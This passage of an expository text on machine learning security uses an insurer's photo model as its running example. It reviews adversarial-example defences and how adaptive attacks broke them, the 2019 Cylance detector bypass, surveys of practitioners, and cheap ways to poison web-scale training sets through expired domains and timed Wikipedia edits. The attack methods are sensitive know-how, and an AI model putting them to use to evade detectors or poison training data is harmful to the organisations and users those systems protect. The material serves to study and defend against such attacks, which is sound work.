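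Athalye and colleagues found other ways to estimate the gradient. Some defences passed the image through a cleaning step that had no usable gradient. Such a step returns an image very similar to the one it receives, so the attacker can run it as normal but calculate the gradient as if it did nothing. Other defences changed the image at random before classifying it, and the attacker can average the gradient over many random changes. With techniques like these, they broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. They also noted that a defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does.

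Almost no designers tested their defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences from three major conferences and defeated all of them. One defence made the network's output vary so sharply that the gradient at any single point was useless. Its designers had reported 50.0% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image, which reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

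Another defence relied on adversarial inputs being unusually sensitive to noise, and its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of them. The new attack reduced the detection rate to zero by copying the internal scores of a normal picture from a different class. A third defence used so much randomness that it misread unaltered pictures between 5% and 10% of the time. An attacker could beat it by resubmitting the same picture until the defence made a mistake.

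Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for the whole field. They also acknowledge that some of the ideas may have merit in another form. Still, the designers of these defences knew about adaptive attacks, and most had tried them. The new attacks used only techniques that were already well known.

No single attack worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. This matters for an outcome like ID.RA-01, which covers identifying an organisation's vulnerabilities. The insurer's scanner can check every server each month without a specialist, but testing a defended classifier properly requires someone to study that particular defence and invent an attack on it. The same difficulty has since arisen with defences for language models.

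### Adversarial training

Two of the nine ICLR defences didn't depend on spoiling the gradient, and both were forms of adversarial training. In adversarial training, engineers attack the model while they are training it and teach it the correct labels for the attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this down as a precise mathematical problem. They took the sum that ordinary training makes as small as possible and put an attacker inside it:

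min over θ of Σ [ max over δ in *S* of *L*(*f*(*xᵢ* + δ; θ), *yᵢ*) ]

Here *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all changes that move no pixel value by more than about 8 steps out of 255. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change in *S* that raises the loss most on each image, and in the outer part, the engineer looks for parameters that keep the loss low despite those changes. If the loss on an image stays small for the worst change in *S*, no change in *S* can make the model misclassify that image.

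Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it. Their program starts from a random permitted change, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has gone over the limit, and repeats. It then adjusts θ using the attacked images and attacks the new model the same way. When they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around the same image, it always ended at a similar loss. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the program gets close to the worst case. They also found that the network had to be considerably larger than one that only handles ordinary images.

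Their best adversarially trained model for CIFAR-10 labelled only 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. Athalye and colleagues, who broke most of the other defences they examined, measured 47% and found no fault with the original claim.

Accuracy under attack has improved since then. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores models with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and invites outsiders to contribute stronger or adaptive attacks because a standard set can miss weaknesses. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, contains a copy of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 table from about 2024. The top entry had 71.07% accuracy under attack, and nobody had yet found an attack that lowered that figure. This is well above 46%, but an attacker could still get a wrong answer for nearly three images in ten, on tiny pictures with only ten possible labels.

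The same model labelled 93.27% of unaltered images correctly, while an ordinary network tested by Athalye and colleagues in 2018 reached 95%. The two networks differ in other ways, so the gap of about two points is only a rough measure of the accuracy lost to the defence. Keeping the gap that small also took 50 million extra synthetic images. If the insurer handled 100,000 claims a year, two points would mean 2,000 more wrong answers, mostly for honest customers.

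*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) cites a proof by Tsipras and colleagues that, for certain tasks, any classifier with high enough accuracy on ordinary inputs must do badly under attack. This trade-off doesn't hold for every task. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits altered to fool it, its error on ordinary digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%.

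### Retraining and patching

Adversarial training resembles patching software but is less reliable. When someone reports a photograph that fools the insurer's model, the engineers add it to the training data with the right label and retrain the model. The patch for Struts closed the vulnerability without changing the rest of the program, but retraining doesn't reliably remove the model's vulnerability or preserve the rest of its behavior.

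Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the vulnerability but did not remove it. Their network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits before the training and 17.9% afterwards. The retrained network also misclassified 19.6% of the digits that had been altered to fool the original one. A software patch that left one in five old attacks working would be unacceptable. When the retrained network was wrong, its confidence still averaged 81.4%, so the insurer couldn't catch the remaining errors by sending doubtful cases to a human assessor.

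Retraining adjusts parameters throughout the network, so the engineers have to check all of the model's ordinary behaviour again. Protection against one kind of change may not extend to others. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on attacks that limit the largest change to any one value gives limited protection against attacks based on a different measure of size. Tramèr and colleagues found several cases in which combining adversarial training with a new technique gave a weaker defence than adversarial training alone, including the defence that fell to 0.16%.

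Retraining works much better if the attacker has to move first. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that an attacker who settles on a fixed method produces a recognisable stream of images. The defender can collect examples and train on them, as spam filters have done for years. The attacker will then change the method, and the defender will have to collect new examples. This is a good way to run a spam filter, where one missed message does little harm, but it suits the insurer less well because a fraudster may need to succeed only once. In either case, the work resembles updating a list of known threats more than fixing a flaw, so the premise that a team can fix flaws one at a time fails here.

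### Randomized smoothing and its certificate

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's output. The proof covers future attacks within that limit as well as known ones. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to get such a proof for networks large enough to handle full-size photographs, which other certified methods couldn't do at the time.

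The method takes any classifier and turns it into a vote. Given a photograph, the program makes many copies, adds different random noise to each one, and asks the classifier to label them all. The most common label wins. Let σ be the strength of the noise and *p* the probability that the classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy. With two classes, the vote can't change as long as the attacker's change to the photograph is shorter than

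*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A normally distributed value has probability *p* of being less than Φ⁻¹(*p*) standard deviations above the mean. For *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 1.28, so if σ is 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The proof works because the attacker's change moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only a little, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst classifier that could have produced the original vote, which is one whose boundary lies straight across the attacker's path. After a change δ of length ‖δ‖, even this worst classifier still gives the winning label with probability

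Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, a change of length 0.5 gives Φ(1.28 − 1), which is about 0.61, so the label still has a majority. At a length of 0.64, the probability falls to one half and the guarantee ends. The argument does not depend on how the network works inside. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee a larger radius from the vote alone.

The length here is the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a length of 0.64 allows an attacker to change one value by nearly two thirds of the range. Spread evenly over the 150,000 values of a 224-by-224 colour photograph, it allows a change to each value of less than half of one of the 255 brightness steps. Changing every value by one full step gives a length of about 1.5, more than twice the radius. The change that fooled GoogLeNet was roughly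 that size, so a certificate of 0.64 wouldn't have covered it.

Larger radii are possible, but certified accuracy falls as the radius grows. Cohen and colleagues report these results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs on which random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. "Certified accuracy" is the share of test photographs that the model labels correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius.

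| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise gives larger certificates but hides more of the picture, so the figures in the last column fall. The program can only estimate *p* from a sample of noisy copies, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The insurer can make this chance as small as it likes by labelling more copies, which takes more computation per claim.

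A certificate also does not cover changes that are large in L2 length but look minor to a person. Shifting the whole photograph sideways by one pixel is usually a large change by this measure, as is cropping it or putting a sticker on the car. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work that certifies regions of other shapes, along with several negative results about smoothing, but any region still excludes some changes. A certificate also guarantees only that the label is stable, even if it is wrong. If a fraudster submits a genuine photograph of somebody else's wreck, the model's answer may still have a strong certificate.

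### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Since no classifier resists all small changes, the insurer might settle for a model that withholds its answer when a photograph looks suspicious and passes the claim to a human. In the CSF this would come under Detect, for example in DE.CM-09, which covers monitoring software and its data. Detection seems easier than classification because a detector only has to detect that something is wrong, without recovering the correct label.

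Tramèr proved that detecting adversarial inputs is not much easier than classifying them correctly. Suppose a detector works for all changes up to size ε. It labels the original photograph correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels each altered version within ε. Tramèr showed how to turn this detector into a classifier that correctly labels every altered version within ε/2 and never rejects one.

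The classifier receives a photograph that someone may have altered by up to ε/2. If the detector accepts it, the classifier uses the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches the images within ε/2 of the one it received until it finds one that the detector accepts. The search must succeed, because the original photograph is within that distance and the detector accepts it. The image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. The detector is reliable within that distance, so it correctly labels any image it accepts there.

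Tramèr uses the theorem to judge whether a claim about a detector is plausible. The theorem doesn't prove that good detectors are impossible, and it doesn't give the insurer a better classifier, because the search would take far too long to run on a real network. Researchers know of no way to make classifiers more robust by giving them more computing time at the point of use, and the evidence suggests that robustness is limited mainly by a shortage of training data. So if a detector's claimed performance implies a classifier far better than any that exists, the detector is probably not as good as its designers think.

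Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and 12 failed. One detector's designers had reported 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes up to 2.9 in L2 length. That result implies a classifier with 75% accuracy for changes up to 1.45, but the best known classifier reached only 30%. Most of the designers had tested only against fixed attacks. The theorem closely matches practice for certified defences, whose accuracy figures are proven. The best certified classifier that Tramèr considered reached 39% for changes of up to 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% for changes of up to 8/255. The ability to refuse inputs roughly doubled the size of change the system could handle and provided no further gain.

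The Detect Function normally gives an organisation a chance to notice attackers it failed to keep out, as Equifax eventually did. The insurer has no such second chance with an adversarial photograph, because a model that can't label the photograph correctly probably can't tell that it is suspicious either. The second-network detectors also raised many false alarms when Carlini and Wagner tested them on CIFAR-10, flagging 40% of natural images in order to catch 70% of the altered ones.

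The insurer may do better by monitoring how customers use the service. A black-box attacker usually has to send in many versions of a photograph, and even a few hundred nearly identical pictures of one bumper would stand out in a log. Tramèr's theorem doesn't limit this kind of ordinary monitoring, but monitoring won't catch a fraudster who prepares the photograph on their own model and submits it once. The theorem also applies only where there is a proper measure of distance between images, so it leaves open whether detectors could work better against stickers and other patches.

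### Whether attackers need tiny changes

In almost all of these experiments, the attacker receives a randomly chosen image, may change it only slightly, and succeeds if the label changes. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and they couldn't find a convincing one.

The attackers Gilmer and colleagues did find had much more freedom. People who illegally stream a boxing match have to get past software that recognises copyrighted video, but their viewers will accept a cropped picture or a wide border. Spammers who hide text in images compose the whole image themselves. Malware writers can change their code in any way that keeps it working, which is how researchers evaded the commercial malware detector Cylance in 2019. Many papers cite as motivation an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that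 a self-driving car ignores it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that such an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

Gilmer and colleagues also doubt that the usual defences are worth their drawbacks. A self-driving car already has to cope with stop signs that are missing or have blown over in the wind. A classifier that resists invisible changes but misses more ordinary signs could make the car less safe. The little evidence about real criminals supports the objection, since the makers of the phishing pages that Vassilev and colleagues describe mostly used crude edits.

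Mądry and colleagues had given the reasoning for a reply a year earlier, when they described robustness against a well-defined class of attackers as a stepping stone to fully resistant models. A fraudster who can crop, repaint and restage a photograph can also change each pixel slightly, so a model that fails against an attacker limited to small pixel changes will also fail against the fraudster. The narrow rules also make progress measurable. "Any photograph that an assessor would accept" is a realistic limit on an attacker, but nobody can write it as a formula, and without a formula Athalye and colleagues could not have shown so clearly that the defences they studied did not work.

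The reply is a good defence of the research, because a model that resists every attack must resist tiny changes, and we are still some way from having a model that does even that. But it doesn't show that an organisation should pay for such resistance first. If a fraudster can fool the model by photographing the car from a flattering angle, or by photographing a different car, then a model that withstands invisible changes will hardly reduce the insurer's losses, and it will be less accurate on honest claims. The insurer would probably get more for its money by sending an assessor to see the car whenever a large payout depends on the model's answer. The assessor will catch many of the crude frauds, and the invisible changes won't matter, because they exist only in the photograph.

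## The Cylance malware detector, evaded in 2019

Older antivirus products compare each file with signatures, patterns taken from malware that analysts have already studied. CylancePROTECT, a product of BlackBerry Cylance, instead used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or benign, so it didn't need a signature for each piece of malware. In July 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, showed how to get well-known malware past it.

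### How the malware got through

A detector like this one measures various features of a file, and the network combines them into a score. Features that are common in legitimate software pull the score towards "benign". Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight studied the product and found that it gave far too much weight to features of one popular video game. SC Media traced the bias to exceptions that Cylance's programmers had made for the game, perhaps to avoid false alarms. When Ashkenazy and Zini added some of the game's features to malicious files, the product passed most of them as benign. They didn't have to rewrite the malware, or keep their changes small as attackers do in most experiments on image classifiers.

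According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the method worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) publishes notices about security flaws with US government sponsorship. Its notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), puts the reported success rate at about 85% and adds Cylance's own figure of 50%, from internal tests. CERT/CC considered the attack easy at either rate. Even at 50%, a criminal with five malicious programs would have a 97% chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts were independent.

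Ashkenazy said that the analysis, the bypass and the blog post took about a week in total. Finding the bias required skill, but CERT/CC warned that unsophisticated attackers could then use it on any malicious program.

Skylight chose Cylance because Ashkenazy wanted to test the idea of relying on AI alone, and Cylance was well known for that approach and easy to download. He suspected that two other AI-based products had similar weaknesses and thought that Symantec and Trend Micro, which relied less on AI, were at less risk. But the published results cover only Cylance, so they don't show how common the weakness was across the industry.

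### Disclosure and the update

Skylight published its findings on 18 July without telling Cylance first. Researchers usually give a vendor time to prepare a fix, and *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019) criticised Skylight for not doing so. Ashkenazy and Zini replied that they hadn't considered the problem a software vulnerability. Cylance disputed Skylight's claim that the bypass was "universal", but called the problem a vulnerability. The disagreement matters because disclosure procedures apply to vulnerabilities, and people who find a weakness in a model may not realise that the procedures apply to their findings.

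Cylance announced a fix on 21 July, three days after the blog post. The company added checks to the part of the product that reads files, so that manipulated features wouldn't affect the score. It also changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. Customers didn't have to do anything, because the product installed the update when it next connected to Cylance's servers. Equifax, by contrast, had to find its vulnerable server before anyone could patch it.

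Cylance told CERT/CC that it had "fully remediated" the vulnerability, but CERT/CC expected the update only to stop Skylight's version of the attack and make similar ones harder to find. It thought that the remaining features "almost certainly" still allowed attackers to evade the detector. It inferred this from attacks on other neural networks, such as those for face recognition, rather than from testing the updated product. CERT/CC acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files limits attackers more than the structure of images does.

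Ashkenazy had predicted that Cylance could quickly block the features he had used, but that attackers would easily get around the block. Correcting the bias would mean choosing new features, retraining the model and carefully validating the result. He said this was possible, but not comparable to sending out a new virus signature. Cylance's fix went further than a block, although three days was a short time for the work he described.

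The update was therefore a conventional patch for the one bias Skylight had found. It didn't remove the general weakness, which is that a model that learns from examples can give too much weight to features an attacker can copy.

### The four Functions in the Cylance case

Suppose the insurer ran CylancePROTECT on its office computers. Under Identify, it could easily list the product, which has a name, a vendor and a version. Finding the flaw would have been harder, because CERT/CC's notice gives no CVE number that a scanner could look up. CERT/CC assigned its own reference number but left the details of the severity score blank. Seven months after the disclosure, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* that it still wasn't clear how to score vulnerabilities in machine learning.

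The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also had trouble describing the flaw. In the emailed version of *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), CISA warned that an attacker could "take control of an affected system". Unlike exploiting a flaw such as the one in Struts, fooling a malware detector doesn't by itself give anyone control of a computer. The version on CISA's website correctly says that an attacker could bypass detection.

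Under Protect, the automatic update and the insurer's other safeguards would have helped. CERT/CC recommended defence in depth, with additional checks at the mail server, the web proxy or the network. Integrity360's *BlackBerry Cylance Resolution on Bypass Disclosure* passed on the vendor's advice to limit administrator privileges and to set the product's script control and memory protection to block threats. Malware that runs under an account with few privileges can do less damage, even if the model classifies it as harmless.

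These layers do different jobs, unlike the stacked defences for image classifiers. A criminal can download the antivirus product and study it, but will find it much harder to test an attack against the insurer's mail filter and network rules. Ashkenazy and Zini also recommended combining machine learning with older methods. They admitted that vendors would then lose some of the appeal of a pure AI product, which was supposed to use few resources and rarely need updates.

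The failure would have done the most damage to the Detect function, because the product was one of the tools the insurer used to detect attacks. Malware that the model classifies as benign raises no alarm, so the insurer's screens would look the same as on a day without attacks. Equifax's traffic inspection device also failed without raising an alarm, but Equifax could restore it by renewing a certificate. The insurer would have to notice the malware by its behaviour, or scan its old files again with the updated model.

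The vendor did most of the Respond work by writing and distributing the fix. The insurer would still have had to check whether any malware had evaded the detector before 21 July. CERT/CC describes what researchers achieved with test files and reports no attacks on customers, so the case demonstrates a weakness in a real product but can't be used to estimate how often criminals exploit such weaknesses.

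### What real attackers do

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers mostly use simple tactics against machine learning systems. The idea grew out of a July 2022 research seminar where people from industry kept remarking that real attackers guess. The group, which included staff from Meta and Norton, then looked for evidence in deployed systems.

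An initial search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. The Cylance case doesn't contradict this because the attackers were researchers, although the AI Incident Database holds a copy of Skylight's post and the vulnerability database AVID (2023) classes the bypass as an adversarial example.

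The group also ran the phishing page study that Vassilev and colleagues describe, using data from a security company's deep learning detector. According to the presentation by Apruzzese and colleagues, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples in July 2022, while Vassilev and colleagues give 4,600. The vast majority simply looked different from anything in the training data. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reproduces a tally of the 100 evasive pages, of which 25 changed the style of the company's name, 16 left the name out, 11 stretched the logo and 6 disguised the words "log in".

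These pages are good evidence that crude tricks work against a modern detector, but weaker evidence that attackers use only crude tricks, because the sample contains only pages the detector was uncertain about. The detector might have confidently classified a carefully optimised page as legitimate, and then nobody would have sent it to an expert for review.

Facebook's spam filter shows why the textbook black-box attack, which depends on a clear answer to each query, can be difficult in practice. The filter's four layers all combine machine learning with other techniques. The early layers block attacks that rely on volume, including attempts to probe the system with many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system also combines the results of several layers and doesn't respond instantly, so a spammer may not know which layer blocked a message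 or whether a model was involved.

The argument also concerns how much effort and money an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of adversarial machine learning. Researchers usually measure the effort of an attack by counting queries, but a criminal may care more about the days of work. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among 1,549 at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, and none measured the human effort.

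The Cylance bypass only partly fits this account. Ashkenazy and Zini didn't need gradients, but they spent a week on skilled analysis rather than just guessing, and anyone could copy the result. Criminals can share such work as they share software exploits, so an attack that takes too much effort for each of them to develop alone may still become common.

Apruzzese and colleagues are more cautious in the paper than in its title. They call proving that no attacker uses gradients a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a proof that is practically impossible to supply. They ask for research on forensic methods that could recognise adversarial examples after an attack, and their presentation ends by admitting that they can't yet prove whether attackers use gradients.

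### What practitioners report

Kumar and colleagues, all of Microsoft, interviewed people at 28 organisations about how they protected their machine learning systems. At each one, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and ten were cybersecurity companies.

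Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they didn't secure their machine learning systems and lacked the right tools to do so. (The figure in the paper's introduction is 25 out of 28.) Five of the 28 had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst said the main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose data poisoning and two chose adversarial examples.

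Many of the security analysts assumed that popular machine learning libraries were already secure against such attacks. Some organisations that bought machine learning as a service expected the provider to deal with the problem. Cylance's customers also relied on their vendor, which did deal with it. But a library's publisher can't retrain a model that the insurer built from its own photographs.

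The sample included no startups, and most of the organisations were based in the United States or Europe. Twenty-two of the 28 were in security-sensitive fields, so organisations in general may have been even less prepared. The interviews measured preparation and concern, not the number of attacks.

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners anonymously, from organisations in at least 26 countries. They asked whether the practitioners had ever experienced a circumvention of their AI systems or workflows, and invited them to describe it. Twenty-four people (17.3%) said yes, but they described very different things.

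| What the reply described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion or poisoning of a model | 5 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other conventional attack, such as a botnet | 4 |
| Too little detail to tell | 9 |

The five replies in the first row make up 3.6% of the sample. Three described evasion, but two of these concerned image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles that the respondents doubted anyone had caused on purpose. In one of the two poisoning cases, a partner company's employees had to label training data for a system they feared would replace them, and they stalled or sabotaged the work. An employer could address that threat with ordinary measures, such as checking a sample of the labels and treating the labellers better.

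About half of the respondents thought an attack within the next year was unlikely, and 17.2% thought it likely. People who dismissed evasion or poisoning most often said that an attacker couldn't reach the necessary data. That argument is reasonable for a model that runs only inside a company, but poor for the insurer, whose customers send in the photographs.

The survey can't give a reliable attack rate. Grosse and colleagues recruited participants mainly through direct messages and online communities, and nine of those they contacted declined because the topic seemed irrelevant or unfamiliar. As many as 35 participants were academics without industry experience, which may have lowered the count. The question also covered each person's whole experience rather than a fixed period, so 3.6% isn't an annual figure.

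More recent research still treats gradient attacks by criminals as unproven. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges the argument that real attackers don't use them. It suggests that an attacker could instead try random changes and keep whichever works best, which is much the same strategy without calculating gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can't see the gradients of a model that detects network intrusions, or easily query it. It also repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a model. It cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others for this claim, so it shows that the view persists but adds no new count of attacks.

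### Few attacks or few records

The practitioners' answers partly support the argument that ordinary security already covers most real attacks on models. Grosse and colleagues asked them about the most pressing security challenges for AI, and classed 35 of their concerns as conventional security and 21 as attacks on machine learning. Ten of the 24 reported circumventions were data breaches or other familiar attacks. An organisation with a limited budget would be sensible to fix its passwords and permissions before paying for adversarial training.

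But ordinary security doesn't stop every simple attack. Stretching a logo takes no mathematics, yet it helped a phishing page confuse a commercial detector, and the company needed experts to sort the uncertain pages by hand. In these cases the weakness is in the model, even if the attacker has never heard of adversarial machine learning.

The low counts are also hard to interpret because few organisations are equipped to notice an attack. Kumar and colleagues found that most security engineers couldn't detect or respond to attacks on machine learning systems. Incidents can also go uncounted when they are reported. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, one respondent described users who tested comments to learn what set off the spam and abuse filters, then shared what they learned so that others could get past them. This is evasion by trial and error, but the respondent mentioned it in answer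 to a question about a different attack, and it isn't among the five cases. Mistakes can also inflate the count, as the two doubtful vehicle cases show.

There is therefore much better evidence that crude evasion happens than that sophisticated evasion is rare. Still, if malware gets past a detector and locks a company's files, the company will record a ransomware attack even if nobody recognises the evasion. It may never ask why the detector passed the file, since every antivirus product misses some malware. Records of such attacks probably leave out the cause more than the damage.

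The insurer's photo model is different because a wrong verdict is itself the loss. A fraudulent write-off looks like any other claim, and if someone notices the error, it looks like an ordinary mistake by the model. The insurer could estimate what wrong verdicts cost by sending assessors to a random sample of cars and comparing their verdicts with the model's, even if it couldn't tell which errors were attacks.

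## Poisoned web datasets

The Cylance bypass and the phishing pages targeted models already in use. To poison a model, an attacker has to get bad examples into its training data. At the insurer, this takes little more than filing a claim, because the company trains on its customers' photographs. The largest models, however, learn from billions of images and pages on the public web, and most research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could change some of them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this and estimates how much data an attacker could reach with each.

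### Links that change after publication

Large image datasets are often published as lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, for example, has five billion entries, each giving an image's address and a caption. The images would take up several hundred terabytes, and distributing copies raises privacy and copyright problems, so the maintainers publish the list and anyone training a model downloads the images from the original websites. That may happen years later, and nothing guarantees that the images are still the ones the maintainers saw. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for attacks that exploit this.

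The simplest version requires no hacking, because anyone can register a domain name that its owner has failed to renew. The new owner can then put any picture at any address under that name. The attacker can't change the captions, which are in the published list, but can look for domains whose captions already suit the attack.

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets to see which had expired and were for sale. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images listed in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. The table shows roughly what $1,000 would have bought in five of the datasets.

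| Dataset | Released | Images | Share buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 0.12% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 0.61% |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on its release day an attacker could already have bought enough expired domains to control 0.1% of its data for less than $1,000.

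Carlini and colleagues tested whether shares this small could affect a trained model. They replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on the result. Their attacks made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time and made a filter for sexual content flag a chosen picture more than 90% of the time.

The researchers also checked that people still download these datasets. They bought six expired domains from each list, served no images from them, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of earlier attacks. One domain fitted the pattern of an attack, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. The attack was cheap and had been possible for years, but nobody had found a real case of it.

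### Edits timed to a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and an attacker can use this to poison a training set even though other editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia doesn't let programs crawl its live pages, so people who train models use the complete copies it offers, called snapshots. A snapshot contains whatever was on the page at the moment of copying, even if an editor removes it a minute later. An attacker who knows that moment can make the edit just before it, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

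The moment is easy to predict. Wikipedia copies its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, taking the articles in order of their ID numbers at a steady pace for nearly a day. It also publishes the time at which each snapshot starts. An attacker can therefore estimate when the program will reach an article from when it reached the same article last time:

expected time ≈ start of this snapshot + (time of the last copy − start of the last snapshot)

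Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour of the copying. About 32% of reversions take longer than an hour. From these figures, they calculated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the articles in the English snapshot. They made no edits, and they acknowledge that Wikipedia would block anyone who tried to change so many articles at once. But an attacker would need to change far fewer. Most of the smaller Wikipedias they studied were even easier to poison, with a median of 8.2% of articles, and models for those languages often depend more heavily on Wikipedia.

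"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" suggests two remedies. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker would have to keep a bad edit in place all day to be sure it was copied. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so for about 89.5% of articles, an edit made at a random time would stay out of the copy. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each copy back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Of the vandalism that editors eventually revert, they have historically undone 50% within five minutes and 90% within a day. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the problem. Neither remedy would do much about a subtle edit to an article that hardly anyone reads.

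### Hashes and their limits

Software distributors have long published cryptographic hashes so that users can detect whether a file changed between publication and download. A hash is a short string calculated from the file. Changing even one bit gives a different hash, and nobody knows how to make a second file that matches a hash from a standard method such as SHA-256. Many installation programs check the hash automatically and reject a file that doesn't match. The CSF covers this practice in ID.RA-09, which calls for checking the authenticity and integrity of hardware and software before use.

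Checking files against hashes works almost unchanged for image datasets, because images are files too. The maintainers add each image's hash to the dataset's list of URLs, and the download program discards any image that no longer matches its hash. After Carlini and colleagues contacted all the maintainers, six datasets began to include SHA-256 hashes: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged.

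Publishing hashes isn't enough, though. Two old face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had them, but of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one could check them. Equifax had a similar problem with its traffic inspection device. Three datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

The check also discards a lot of data. CC3M listed 3.3 million images in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of them were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the rest. Requiring matching hashes would therefore discard 62% of the available images, almost all of them presumably harmless. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of them. But attackers can design images to fool a perceptual hash, much as they fool a classifier, so it gives little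 protection against deliberate poisoning.

A cryptographic hash can show that an image has changed since the maintainers calculated the hash, but not whether the image was harmless at that point. If an attacker had already bought the domain and poisoned the image, the poisoned image will match the hash. This is a particular risk when maintainers add hashes to an old list without having kept the original files.

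Conventional software has this limit too, since a supplier may publish a correct hash for a program that already contains malicious code. But an analyst can examine the program and find the malicious lines. A photograph from a clean-label attack may show nothing suspicious, and nobody can look through billions of pictures.

General web pages don't even have a trusted original to compare with. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for language models, covers sites whose owners constantly change them for legitimate reasons. Carlini and colleagues suggest that users might trust an image and its caption only if the same pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to poison many websites, which is harder but still possible.

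### The 250-document experiment

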